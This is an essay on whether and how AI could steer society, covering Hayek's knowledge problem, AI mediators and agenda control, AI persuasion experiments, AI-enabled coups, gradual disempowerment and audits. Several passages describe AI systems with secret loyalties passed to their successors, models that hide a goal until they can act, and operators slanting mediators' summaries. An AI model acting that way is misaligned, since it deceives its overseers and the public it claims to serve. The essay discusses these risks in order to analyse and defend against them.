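In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) made a broader argument based on a distinction between two kinds of complexity. Scientists can predict the pressure of a gas from averages, without following each molecule, but averages aren't enough to predict what happens in a society, because that also depends on how particular individuals are connected.

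The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated the difference with a crowd of 100 people. One will start a riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last person, who needs 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the first person would riot and nobody would follow, even though the average willingness to riot would be almost the same in both crowds.

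Hayek thought that in such cases we can make only "pattern predictions". Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can tell which game the players are playing and what sort of moves to expect, but to predict who will win, they might have to know the state of every player's attention, muscles, heart and lungs at each moment. He concluded that people should tend society as a gardener tends plants, by providing good conditions for growth, rather than shape it as a craftsman shapes his handiwork. Otherwise they might destroy "a civilization which no brain has designed".

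*Law, Legislation and Liberty*, which Hayek published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979, distinguishes made orders from grown ones. Leaders direct a made order, such as a company or an army, towards a purpose. Grown orders, such as languages and markets, form as people follow shared rules, and they can use far more knowledge than any leader has. Hayek argues that a legislature can improve a grown order by changing general rules that apply to everybody, but tends to do damage when it gives specific commands. For example, he would accept a law that makes every mine pay for the harm it does to others, but would be suspicious of a command that one mine produce 30 tonnes in March.

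He also accepted that grown rules can develop badly and need correction. He proposed a constitution with an assembly that could pass only general rules. Each year, the citizens who turned 45 would elect members from their own age group for 15-year terms, so that members wouldn't depend on the parties or the next election. Although he opposed designing societies, he had designed the rules within which everything else would grow, which is a very indirect form of steering.

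Hayek's lecture is weaker on why markets spread. He said that the market regularly displaces other kinds of order, unless governments suppress it, because it uses more dispersed knowledge than they do. But an order can also spread by winning a competition whose result few people would have chosen, as farming may have done.

He also said confidently that government efforts to raise demand would make large-scale unemployment inevitable later. Yet he admitted that nobody could measure the distortions he blamed for unemployment or test his theory with statistics. He said he preferred true but imperfect knowledge to false precision. A reader who accepts his view of the limits of knowledge has reason to doubt this diagnosis too.

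### Could a computer replace the market?

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises and Hayek that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus.

In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that his task had become easier because planners could put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, but still useful where the equations were too complex for any computer.

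Hayek answered this argument in his lecture, although he didn't name Lange. He agreed that modern computers could easily make predictions from all the facts, but thought the real difficulty was finding the facts. In the example, anyone who has the last column of the table can work out with a pencil who should give up tin. Hayek cited sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who wrote that the mathematical price of a good depends on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

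The question is therefore whether AI could fill in that column. In "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that it might fill in much more of it than was possible before. Local knowledge stayed local partly because it took a lot of work to write down, and partly because no head office could read it all. AI systems can record what a mechanic hears in an engine or what customers say to a salesperson, and can process this knowledge on a huge scale. They think this could shift the balance towards central control, for example through larger firms.

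The British tool that sorted the responses about water shows that reading them is already cheap, but it could sort only what people chose to write.

Parson tested the idea further in a thought experiment about an AI called Max, which has unlimited computing power and runs the economy. He considered three ways in which Max could work:

- Max orders how much of everything people should produce. Parson thinks this would fail however powerful Max was, because the people who carry out the orders and report the results would still have interests of their own.
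- Max sets all the prices, as Lange's planning board would have done. This avoids some of these problems.
- Max lets markets set prices, then adds taxes or subsidies for the harms and benefits that prices leave out. Parson finds this the most promising.

The tin market shows how the third version would work. Suppose tin costs $20,000 a tonne to produce and each tonne also does $5,000 of harm to people downstream. Max adds a $5,000 tax, the price rises to $25,000, and the toy maker switches to plastic. The switch costs the toy maker only $2,000 a tonne and spares the people downstream $5,000, and Max doesn't need to know anything about toys to bring it about.

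Max still needs a figure for the harm, which depends on how much the people downstream mind the pollution, and they have a reason to exaggerate. This is a smaller version of Hayek's problem, with one number to estimate instead of thousands. Max would also need instructions about what counts as a harm. A tax on meat to reflect animal suffering might change the world more than any improvement in efficiency, and Max could not work out from price data whether to impose it.

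### Knowledge that appears only when people act

Economists who follow Hayek argue that even an AI that could read everything would miss some knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Hayek made this point in his 1968 lecture "Competition as a Discovery Procedure". The toy maker might not have known that plastic would do until tin passed $22,000 and somebody tried it. People's preferences may also form as they choose. The models that imitated Brazilian voters often got individual choices wrong, even though the proposals already existed.

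A very capable AI could run some of the experiments itself, by testing materials in simulation or carrying out thousands of small trials. But like competing firms, it would then be learning from experiments whose results it couldn't know when it drew up its plan, so Hayek's argument leads back to Popper's.

A second answer is that AI would make the planner more able but also make the economy harder to plan. With AI of their own, households and companies would invent more products, react faster and try to anticipate the planner's decisions. A million agents can form about 500 billion pairs, and two million can form about two trillion. If the planner had to model every pair, doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple its work, so doubling its computing power would not be enough to keep up.

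It isn't clear how far this argument goes. A planner may not need to model every pair, since many relationships are too weak to matter. AI agents might also be easier to predict than people, judging by how similar the delegates' opinions on Habermolt were. If most people left their decisions to copies of a few models, a planner with access to those models could forecast many of those decisions. That would make planning easier by removing some of the variety that made local knowledge valuable. The planner could also stay ahead by keeping most of the computing power for itself, but then it would have less need for anyone else's consent.

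### Power without knowledge

Jeffrey Friedman, an American political theorist, extended these doubts to ordinary government. Assadi recommends Friedman's *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) as the beginning of a sceptical case. In it, Friedman argued that anyone who tries to solve social problems through policy, whether an expert or a voter, needs four kinds of knowledge: which problems are real and serious, what causes them, which measures would work against them, and what downsides those measures would have, including unintended effects.

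He thought these are so hard to know mainly because people act on their own interpretation of their situation, and interpretations differ. Suppose a government pays parents $500 for each child they vaccinate. Some parents take the money gladly, while others conclude that the vaccine must be dangerous if the state has to pay people to accept it. The official who designed the payment would have to know how many parents think each way, and those numbers could change after a single news story.

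AI could help by interviewing far more people than any ministry could, but only if it reported their ideas accurately. The official would have learned very little about the suspicious parents from delegates like Habermolt's, which seemed to express their model's own view.

Friedman's remedy was to make it easier for people to leave. A worker can quit a bad job, or a family can move out of a failing town, without knowing what caused the problem or how to solve it. This fits MacAskill's world of many societies that people could move between. Leaving doesn't help with problems that affect everybody, such as a damaged ozone layer.

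His argument doesn't support leaving things alone either. If people know little about the effects of intervening, they also know little about the effects of not intervening, so a sceptic needs some reason to expect drift to go well. Hayek's reason was that existing institutions have survived a long process of trial and error. But they survived under past conditions, and a world with digital minds might be very different.

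### Four kinds of steering

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good example of steering with little knowledge. Governments needed to know that CFCs damage the ozone layer to agree to cut them, but they left the search for substitutes to companies that understood refrigerators and spray cans. Some of these substitutes, the HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. So the policy used dispersed knowledge, as Hayek would have wanted, and governments corrected its unforeseen effects in Popper's piecemeal way.

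The objections therefore matter much more for some kinds of steering than for others:

| Kind of steering | Nobody can foresee later discoveries (Popper) | Nobody can collect all the dispersed facts (Hayek) | Nobody knows how people will respond (Friedman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed planning, such as fixing what each industry will produce for 50 years | Strong, since one major discovery can make the plan useless | Strong, and only partly weaker if AI can record local knowledge | Strong, because the plan needs everyone to behave as expected |
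| General rules, such as making polluters pay | Moderate, since the rules need revision as knowledge grows | Weak, though someone must estimate the harm | Moderate, because people may find ways around the rules |
| Reversible experiments, such as a new voting system in one region for ten years | Weak, because results replace much of the forecasting | Moderate, because other regions may differ in ways nobody recorded | Moderate, because people may act differently during a trial |
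| Vetoes on harmful changes, such as the limits on CFCs | Moderate, because people must recognise the harm in time, and a ban may block unknown benefits | Weak, because nobody has to plan the replacement | Moderate, because some people will evade a ban |

A veto can work only if people recognise the harm while they can still stop it. Governments had time to act on CFCs because the damage built up over decades and the ozone layer can recover. They might not have time to stop a digital mind that copied itself across the world's computers. AI systems that searched new technologies for dangers before release would help. This is easier than forecasting history, because the systems need to recognise only certain kinds of disaster.

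A mistaken veto is also hard to notice. When a plan fails, people can see the empty shops, but they can't see the benefits of a technology that was never developed. If one country bans something useful, its citizens can look at what happens in countries that allow it. A worldwide ban removes that comparison, and the only evidence left is what people believed when they imposed it.

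## Who would control the steering mechanism?

Even a simple worldwide ban needs people to write, interpret and enforce it, and those people gain power over everyone else. The best-known version of this worry is in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". In his examples, the people who own aeroplanes can decide who flies in them and can use them to drop bombs, contraception gives the living power over the unborn, and selective breeding would let one generation decide what the next is like.

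Lewis then imagined a generation able to shape its descendants' characters completely. Only a small group within it would do the shaping, so humanity's power over itself would mean a few hundred people ruling billions. Parents and teachers have always tried to form the young, but Lewis thought that their attempts had mostly failed and that they had believed the moral rules they taught also bound them. The new group, whom he called the Conditioners, would choose which rules later generations felt bound by, so no rule would bind the Conditioners themselves.

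C. S. Lewis concluded that the Conditioners, his name for the people who would gain the power to reshape humanity, wouldn't really steer it. If they see every value as something they can manufacture, they have no reason to manufacture one rather than another. They would fall back on their impulses, which come from things like heredity, digestion and the weather, so humanity would drift even under their complete control.

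This conclusion is weaker than the first part of the argument. People who learn how a sense of fairness develops in children don't usually stop caring about fairness. Lewis expected such feelings to survive among the Conditioners only for a time, because they would have to decide whether to keep them, but some might choose to keep them. The first part doesn't depend on a theory of morality, because some people will design and own whatever steering mechanism humanity builds.

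### Ruling without giving orders

Suppose a country holds a national deliberation on whether digital minds may own property, and one company supplies all the software. The company could decide the outcome at eight points without casting a vote or giving an order.

1. Admission. Suppose 55% of the country's ten million adults oppose the idea. If people need a recent phone to sign up, and 60% of opponents but 80% of supporters manage it, the supporters win by 3.6 million votes to 3.3 million. The company might also decide whether the digital minds can vote, and they can copy themselves.
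2. The question. "Should digital minds be able to own property?" and "Should companies keep everything that digital minds earn?" could be about the same law, but people would probably answer them differently.
3. Training. If the trainers gave high marks to moderate-sounding statements, the AI mediator might never draft one that calls for a complete ban.
4. Summaries. The software decides which opinions count as the same opinion, and so which ones look common.
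5. The voting rule. Cohen and Kugelberg's letter made this point about the Habermas Machine, and the order of the votes can matter as much as the rule.
6. The delegates' defaults. In an earlier example, a default that one delegate in five shared turned 45% support into a reported 56%. Here the company would choose the default.
7. Enforcement. The new law might let digital minds own property, but whoever runs the AI system that enforces it could decide that a paid licence to run on a server isn't property.
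8. Computing power. AI delegates and digital minds both need it, and its owner can slow either of them down or switch them off.

Somebody has to make each of these choices, even if the company wants nothing for itself. There is no neutral way to word a question or recruit participants, so a company could bias the result by accident, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the bias was deliberate.

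Online platforms already decide which AI agents to admit. Pattison and colleagues list Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the companies whose terms restrict automated access, and report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with such access. The platforms have some good reasons, such as keeping automated visitors from overloading their sites. But their users had no part in the decision, and Pattison and colleagues want a public debate before private companies settle the matter.

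### The power of a summary

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose 1,000 people comment on the property question. Of these, 400 fear that digital minds would outbid people for homes and farmland, 350 think digital minds deserve to keep their wages, and 250 worry about tax. If the software splits the fear of being outbid into two themes, homes with 210 comments and farmland with 190, wages becomes the most common theme.

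The tests of the British consultation tools wouldn't reveal this, because the software and the human labellers used the same list of themes. They could agree perfectly even if the list split one side's concerns into several themes and kept the other's together. Officials review the list beforehand, but neither splitting concerns nor grouping them is a mistake for them to correct.

Omissions are even harder to catch. A minister can ask whether a sentence in a summary is true, but someone has to read the original comments to find out what the summary left out. Few people will read all 50,000, because the summary is meant to save them that work.

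Small slants also add up when each summary feeds into the next, as in a global deliberation with ten levels. Suppose that at each level the software multiplies the odds in favour of one view by 1.2. A view that 30% of people hold would seem to have 34% support after the first level and 73% after the tenth. Yet anyone comparing a summary with the one below it would find a difference of less than five percentage points. This assumes the same slant at every level, which is likely if one model writes all the summaries.

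### Whoever sets the order

The example of seven people used for the Schulze method also shows how much the order of votes matters. Five prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Suppose a chair holds two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining statement in the second.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C, 5–2 | A beats B, 5–2 | A |
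| C beats A, 4–3 | B beats C, 5–2 | B |
| A beats B, 5–2 | C beats A, 4–3 | C |

The last statement introduced wins, so the chair can get the result they want by introducing their preferred statement last. This requires no cheating, and the minutes will show a majority for the final result.

Voters who look ahead can upset the chair's plan, but only if the chair doesn't expect it. In the first row, these voters know that B would lose to A in the second round and that C would beat A, so their first vote is really a choice between A and C. Four of the seven prefer C to A, so they vote for C, and C wins. But a chair who expects this and wants A can put A against C first and leave B until last. The voters then know that A would beat B and that C would lose to B, so their first vote is really a choice between A and B, and A wins. A chair who knows whether the voters are looking ahead can get any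 of the three results in either case.

The Schulze method prevents this because it compares all the pairs at once, and with these ballots it picks A. But someone still decides which statements people can rank. If B is left out, C beats A by 4–3, even though B would not have won. In the Habermas Machine, the software chooses the statements, and the procedure ends with a vote between the group's first statement and a revision. If these seven people had first chosen A, an operator who preferred C could get C chosen just by having the software offer it as the revision.

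The political scientist Richard McKelvey generalised this problem in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). The later paper proves that when proposals vary in more than one respect, such as budgets that set both taxes and spending, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. Someone who sets the order of votes can even reach a proposal that every voter likes less than one rejected earlier.

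Four plans and three voters are enough to show how that happens:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, S, R, Q |
| 2 | Q, P, S, R |
| 3 | R, Q, P, S |

Q beats P by two votes to one. R then beats Q, and S beats R, both by the same margin. S wins, although all three voters prefer P to S.

In practice, this power has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that majorities move much more easily towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so a plausible series of votes will probably end near the centre. A chair could choose among moderate results but would find it hard to reach an extreme one. This limit protects people less when there are only a few, very different options, such as banning a technology, testing it or allowing it.

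AI could make agenda control easier. A chair used to guess how members would vote, but an AI mediator predicts how each member would rank every statement. Ten statements can be put to a series of votes in about 1.8 million orders, and a computer could check them all in seconds. A chair with access to those predictions could find an order that produces the result they want, or learn that none exists.

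### Changing minds before the vote

The operator might also change what people want before anyone counts their votes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mostly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well AI can do this. They asked people online how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, from 0 to 100. People then talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

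| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies reliably did better than the AI.

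The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable claims a persuader made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Persuaders who made more false claims were hardly more likely to seem dishonest.

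This gives the owner of the computing power a way to favour one side. If two campaigns use AI systems on the same platform, the platform could run one at full speed and hold the other to human speed. In the experiment, the difference between those two settings was about 4 points. A supplier could even refuse to let its models argue for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give power to the companies that build such systems even if every campaign had equal access to them.

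The effect fades, however. Among people the team contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The timing of a vote could therefore matter a great deal. If people vote on the same afternoon they talk with the AI, they vote while its effect is larger, and any irreversible decision they approve will remain after most of the persuasion has worn off.

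It's unclear how much of this would happen outside a study. The participants were paid to have long conversations with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues think such conversations would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, where reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is. But some tools for collective decisions would themselves hold long conversations with people. Habermolt's agents, for example, begin by interviewing their users, and users who have come to be represented are unlikely to be on guard against persuasion.

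These AI systems were also instructed to persuade, while a mediator is supposed to be neutral. In the Habermas Machine experiments, slant was not linked to changes of opinion. That is reassuring about accidental slant, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if an operator deliberately used the same interviews and statements to change people's minds.

### Seizing power outright

Someone who controlled powerful enough AI might not need to win votes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to obey orders, civil servants to carry them out, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. The paper identifies three ways advanced AI could weaken this check.

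- AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and be loyal to a single leader, in a way that human staff rarely are.
- Developers could build AI systems with a secret loyalty. The systems would seem to serve the public while working for one person or a small group, and they could pass this loyalty on when they helped to build their successors.
- A few company executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons development, persuasion and hacking.

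Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. The real figures are unknown, and people influence one another, but the example shows why the number of people a plot needs matters.

The danger could also arise without a plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The army trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order that many human soldiers would refuse.

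An army could also train its robots to refuse illegal orders, and they might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect some pressure to do this, because a military will face close scrutiny when it buys such robots. But the robots' behavior depends on who writes their instructions, and a popular leader may insist on writing them.

The paper acknowledges that all three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of its time. The first two also require governments or armies to rely on AI for essential work. Secret loyalty is the hardest to assess. Researchers have shown that models can hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it, but a laboratory demonstration is much easier than getting a disloyal system through military tests. The risk is higher if one project is far ahead of the others, because its rivals and inspectors may lack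 the skill to find what its developers have hidden.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer but kept its other models running. Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a US government order, received at 5:21 that afternoon, barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

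*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, confirmed the shutdown that night and described the order as the government's biggest step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The order came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for checking advanced models before release.

The government was worried about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that less capable models already on the market could find the same weaknesses. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem. But it had itself limited access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, so the government's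 concern was plausible.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026, for CNN) reports that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases these and future models. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like the government "picking the customers".

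This was a narrow case. It lasted less than three weeks, other models were available, and the reasons given had nothing to do with anyone's opinions. But it shows how quickly someone could stop a steering mechanism that ran on a single company's models. If another country's parliament had been using Fable 5 as an AI mediator, a letter from Washington would have halted its deliberation the same evening, and its members would have had no vote in the government that sent it.

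Anthropic could also control how its models were used. Earlier in the year, it had refused to let the US military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. People who fear AI-enabled coups may welcome a supplier that can refuse a government. But voters hadn't chosen the company's managers, and a different company could use the same power to refuse something the public wanted.

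### Were newspapers any different?

Supporters of these tools can answer that small groups already control much of public life. Newspaper owners decide what goes on the front page, party leaders influence who can stand for election, civil servants write the summaries that ministers read, and committee chairs choose the order of votes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political campaigning is already selective or misleading, so the important comparison is between AI and whatever it replaces. Pattison and colleagues similarly point out that social media feeds already steer people's attention, and suggest that an agent that answers to its user might do so more fairly.

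If AI persuasion becomes cheap, it might also spread influence more widely, because a small charity could argue its case as well as a rich company. AI is in some ways easier to check than a person. An inspector with access to an AI mediator could give it the same 1,000 opinions twice, with the two sides' positions swapped, and see whether it treated both sides alike. The inspector could repeat this test thousands of times, which would be impractical with a human mediator.

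This reply is convincing for most of the eight points of capture, where the problem predates AI and AI could make it better or worse. Two differences count against AI. The first is that the same few models could be used everywhere. Suppose 20 newspapers each have a slant of about 5 points, in directions independent of one another. A reader who averaged them would typically be off by about 1 point. If one model with a 5-point slant wrote the summaries, advised the voters and supplied the delegates' defaults, the full 5 points would remain.

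Second, a slant is harder to see in private conversations. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so rival papers can point out its flaws. An AI system can give each person a different argument, and only the operator can see all of them.

These are differences of degree, and competition between suppliers or access for inspectors could reduce both. The coup argument describes something closer to a difference in kind. A press baron needs editors and journalists, a party leader needs members, and a dictator needs an army. Some of these people share the public's values, and they sometimes resign, leak documents or refuse to shoot. The need for their cooperation has always limited what a ruler could do, much as Lewis's older teachers were limited by the rules they taught. A ruler whose staff were all AI systems would be the first without that limit. AI companies still depend on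 employees who can object to what the company does.

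## Can control be shared without being lost to competition?

An AI company depends on employees who can object to what it does, but competition gives it a reason to depend on them less. If its rivals replace slow human staff with AI systems, it may have to do the same or lose customers. Dividing power among many companies or countries can therefore protect people from a single ruler but still leave them little control over their future.

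Humanity could lose control of its trajectory in two opposite ways. One actor, such as a government, a company or an AI system, could get far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. Alternatively, no actor might get that far ahead, and competition could gradually eliminate whatever doesn't help actors compete, until no one controlled where humanity was heading.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that a country with a large lead in AI could slow down at a dangerous moment, which is much harder with a rival close behind. But such a lead would make that country extremely powerful, and even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour. He therefore prefers a lead held jointly by a coalition of democracies, or one spread among several companies in a single country,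 with strong protections against a seizure of power.

### How competition could squeeze people out

Suppose a haulage company charges $100 for a delivery that costs it $98, and $3 of that cost pays people to review the decisions of its AI systems. If its competitors drop the review, they can charge $97 and still earn $2. If the careful company matches that price, it loses $1 on every delivery, however much its owners value human judgement.

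*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competitive pressure could remove people from economic and political decisions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of output as pay. Businesses supply what people want largely because people do the work and spend what they earn. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive a smaller share of the money.

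Companies today can often keep some scruples and still stay in business. *The Choice Transition* attributes this partly to limits on their competitors, which can't expand overnight and have owners and employees with consciences too. AI-run businesses might have neither limit.

A country could make human review compulsory, which would put its companies on an equal footing. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more such a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries also compete with one another. If some give up part of the gains from AI to keep people in charge, the strongest economies may end up in countries whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

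The remedies can also strengthen a would-be ruler. A government might tax AI companies and share the money among people who had lost their jobs. Its citizens would then depend on its payments, and it would no longer need their taxes, so it would have less reason to listen to them.

This account relies on disputable assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Competition also doesn't always put decent actors at a disadvantage, since two firms that trust each other can skip inspections that their rivals have to pay for.

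Another objection comes from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite. He expects evolution to favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* replies that intelligent people do the selecting and can choose docile, obedient systems even in a ruthless market, though it accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but obedient AI wouldn't have helped the haulage company, because its rivals' systems were doing exactly what their owners wanted.

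### Competition inside the steering body

Assadi notes that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but wouldn't guarantee it. One reason is that competition would continue inside the government. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* compares states with organisms. An organism's cells carry out instructions in the DNA they share, while people in a state compete for money, office and status, and their conflicts drive its policies.

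A world authority might oversee new technologies through ten offices, giving the most staff and computing power each year to those that report the fewest accidents. Some offices would prevent accidents, and others would learn to leave them out of their reports. If omitting accidents took less work than preventing them, the dishonest offices would grow, train the new staff and eventually supply the authority's leaders, although nobody wanted this.

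Schmied, whose comment on *The Choice Transition* raised this problem, adds that learning may require people to try many things and keep what works. If so, blind power-seeking can return wherever a civilisation still wants to improve. In *clarifying the darwinian honeymoon*, he also warns against taking comfort from past progress. Chickens gained food and shelter and grew in number by living with humans, but the economic growth they helped to feed later put them in factory farms. A dominant kind of agent tends to prosper until something outcompetes it, so human success so far is weaker evidence about the future than it seems.

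But a steering authority may not have to eliminate every rivalry. If it sent inspectors to sites chosen at random, its offices would gain less from false reports. It would also have to find and stop new ways of cheating before they spread, which is hard but seems more achievable than ending competition. The inspectors would need enough independence to report findings that embarrass their superiors, so even a single authority would have to divide power internally.

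### A coalition worth joining

One proposal for avoiding both a single ruler and an endless race is a coalition of people and AI systems that makes agreements that benefit every member. Members would need a good understanding of the world and their own interests, easy ways to bargain, and proof that others keep their promises. They would use some of the gains to build defences that make attacks not worthwhile, and some to provide benefits that attract new members.

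Suppose an outsider would gain 5 by joining. If it attacks instead, it loses 20 whatever the outcome and has a probability p of winning 40, so its expected gain is 40p − 20. Joining is better as long as p is below 0.625. If new weapons raise p to 0.7, attacking has an expected gain of 8 and becomes the better choice. Larger benefits would help, since an outsider that gained 10 by joining would attack only if p were above 0.75.

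The proposal therefore depends on defence staying ahead of attack, and nobody can yet know whether it will. It also assumes that AI improves gradually and that no single actor becomes strong enough to ignore the rest. A member that suddenly pulled far ahead would be in State A's position and could demand new terms.

The coalition would do least for those with little to offer. A poor country might grow richer as a member but have no more influence than before, and animals couldn't bargain at all. The coalition's members would also share AI systems that somebody has to build and run, so the coalition would need safeguards against capture by those people as much as a single state would.

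### Rules and audits against hidden loyalties

In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup or planting secret loyalties in the models they help build. Auditors would examine a model's training data and code as well as the model itself. Security measures would have to restrain senior executives too, because the leaders of AI projects are most able to plant such loyalties.

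If one audit has a 60% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, four independent audits would find it about 97% of the time. If all four used the same method, the chance might stay close to 60%, so adding auditors who use different methods helps more than adding auditors who use the same one.

Audits delay each release and show a company's secrets to more people, which puts the company at a disadvantage in a race. Developers already train models on written rules, but much less work has been done on finding loyalties deliberately hidden in them.

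### Wider access and several suppliers

Wider access prevents a few people from keeping the most capable systems for themselves. A parliament's auditors or an opposition party could use the same AI that the head of government uses to examine a new law or look for signs of a plot.

Each new user might also misuse the AI, which was the US government's worry about Fable 5. As a compromise, Forethought recommends sharing such capabilities with several independent groups. OpenAI's vetted partners for GPT-5.6 were such a group, but a list that a company draws up at a government's request is a poor check on that government.

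Having several suppliers protects against a corrupt one. Suppose three companies each provide an AI mediator, and each mediator has an independent 5% chance of secretly favouring the same politician. If a group accepts only results that at least two mediators support, the chance that the politician controls the outcome falls from 5% with a single mediator to about 0.7%. This loses some unity, because the mediators may draft three different statements and someone has to decide whether any two of them agree.

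This reasoning doesn't apply to weapons. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. If five companies supply an army's robots and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is. Using several suppliers instead of one makes the army safer only if the other companies' robots would resist a coup. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person direct enough AI military systems to stage one.

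The events of June 2026 tested this safeguard in a small way. Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to other suppliers, but the same government had a say over OpenAI's newest model too. Having several suppliers in one country protects people from a bad company better than it protects them from that country's government.

### Mediators that outsiders can check

An operator can make part of an AI mediator easy to check by publishing the voting rule and the ballots. Anyone could then work out the Schulze winner, as in the example of the seven people and three statements, and detect a false count.

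Publishing complete ballots could let vote buyers check that sellers voted as agreed. Ten statements can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so a buyer could assign each seller an unusual order for the lower places, then look for it among the published ballots. The operator could instead publish only how many people prefer each statement to each other one. The Schulze method needs only these 45 comparisons, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever added up the ballots.

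The language models are harder to check. Inspectors can run the test of swapping the two sides' positions only if they have access to the model that people actually use. But if everyone has that access, people can also practise writing opinions that mislead the model.

Polis is a partial precedent, because its code is open, but someone still chooses the seed statements and reports the results.

### Who writes a model's rules?

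Audits and tests can show whether a model follows its rules, but someone has to write those rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried having the public write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

1. About 1,000 Americans voted on rules for how an AI system should behave, and could propose rules of their own, on Polis.
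2. The organisers selected rules according to the votes, then grouped and rewrote them as a list of principles, known as a constitution.
3. Anthropic trained a model on this constitution by its usual method, in which a model judges its own answers against written principles.
4. The team compared the result with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the publicly informed model performed at least as well as the other model, and describes this as a step towards more democratic AI. A written constitution is also easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of ratings by hired workers. But the paper cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone.

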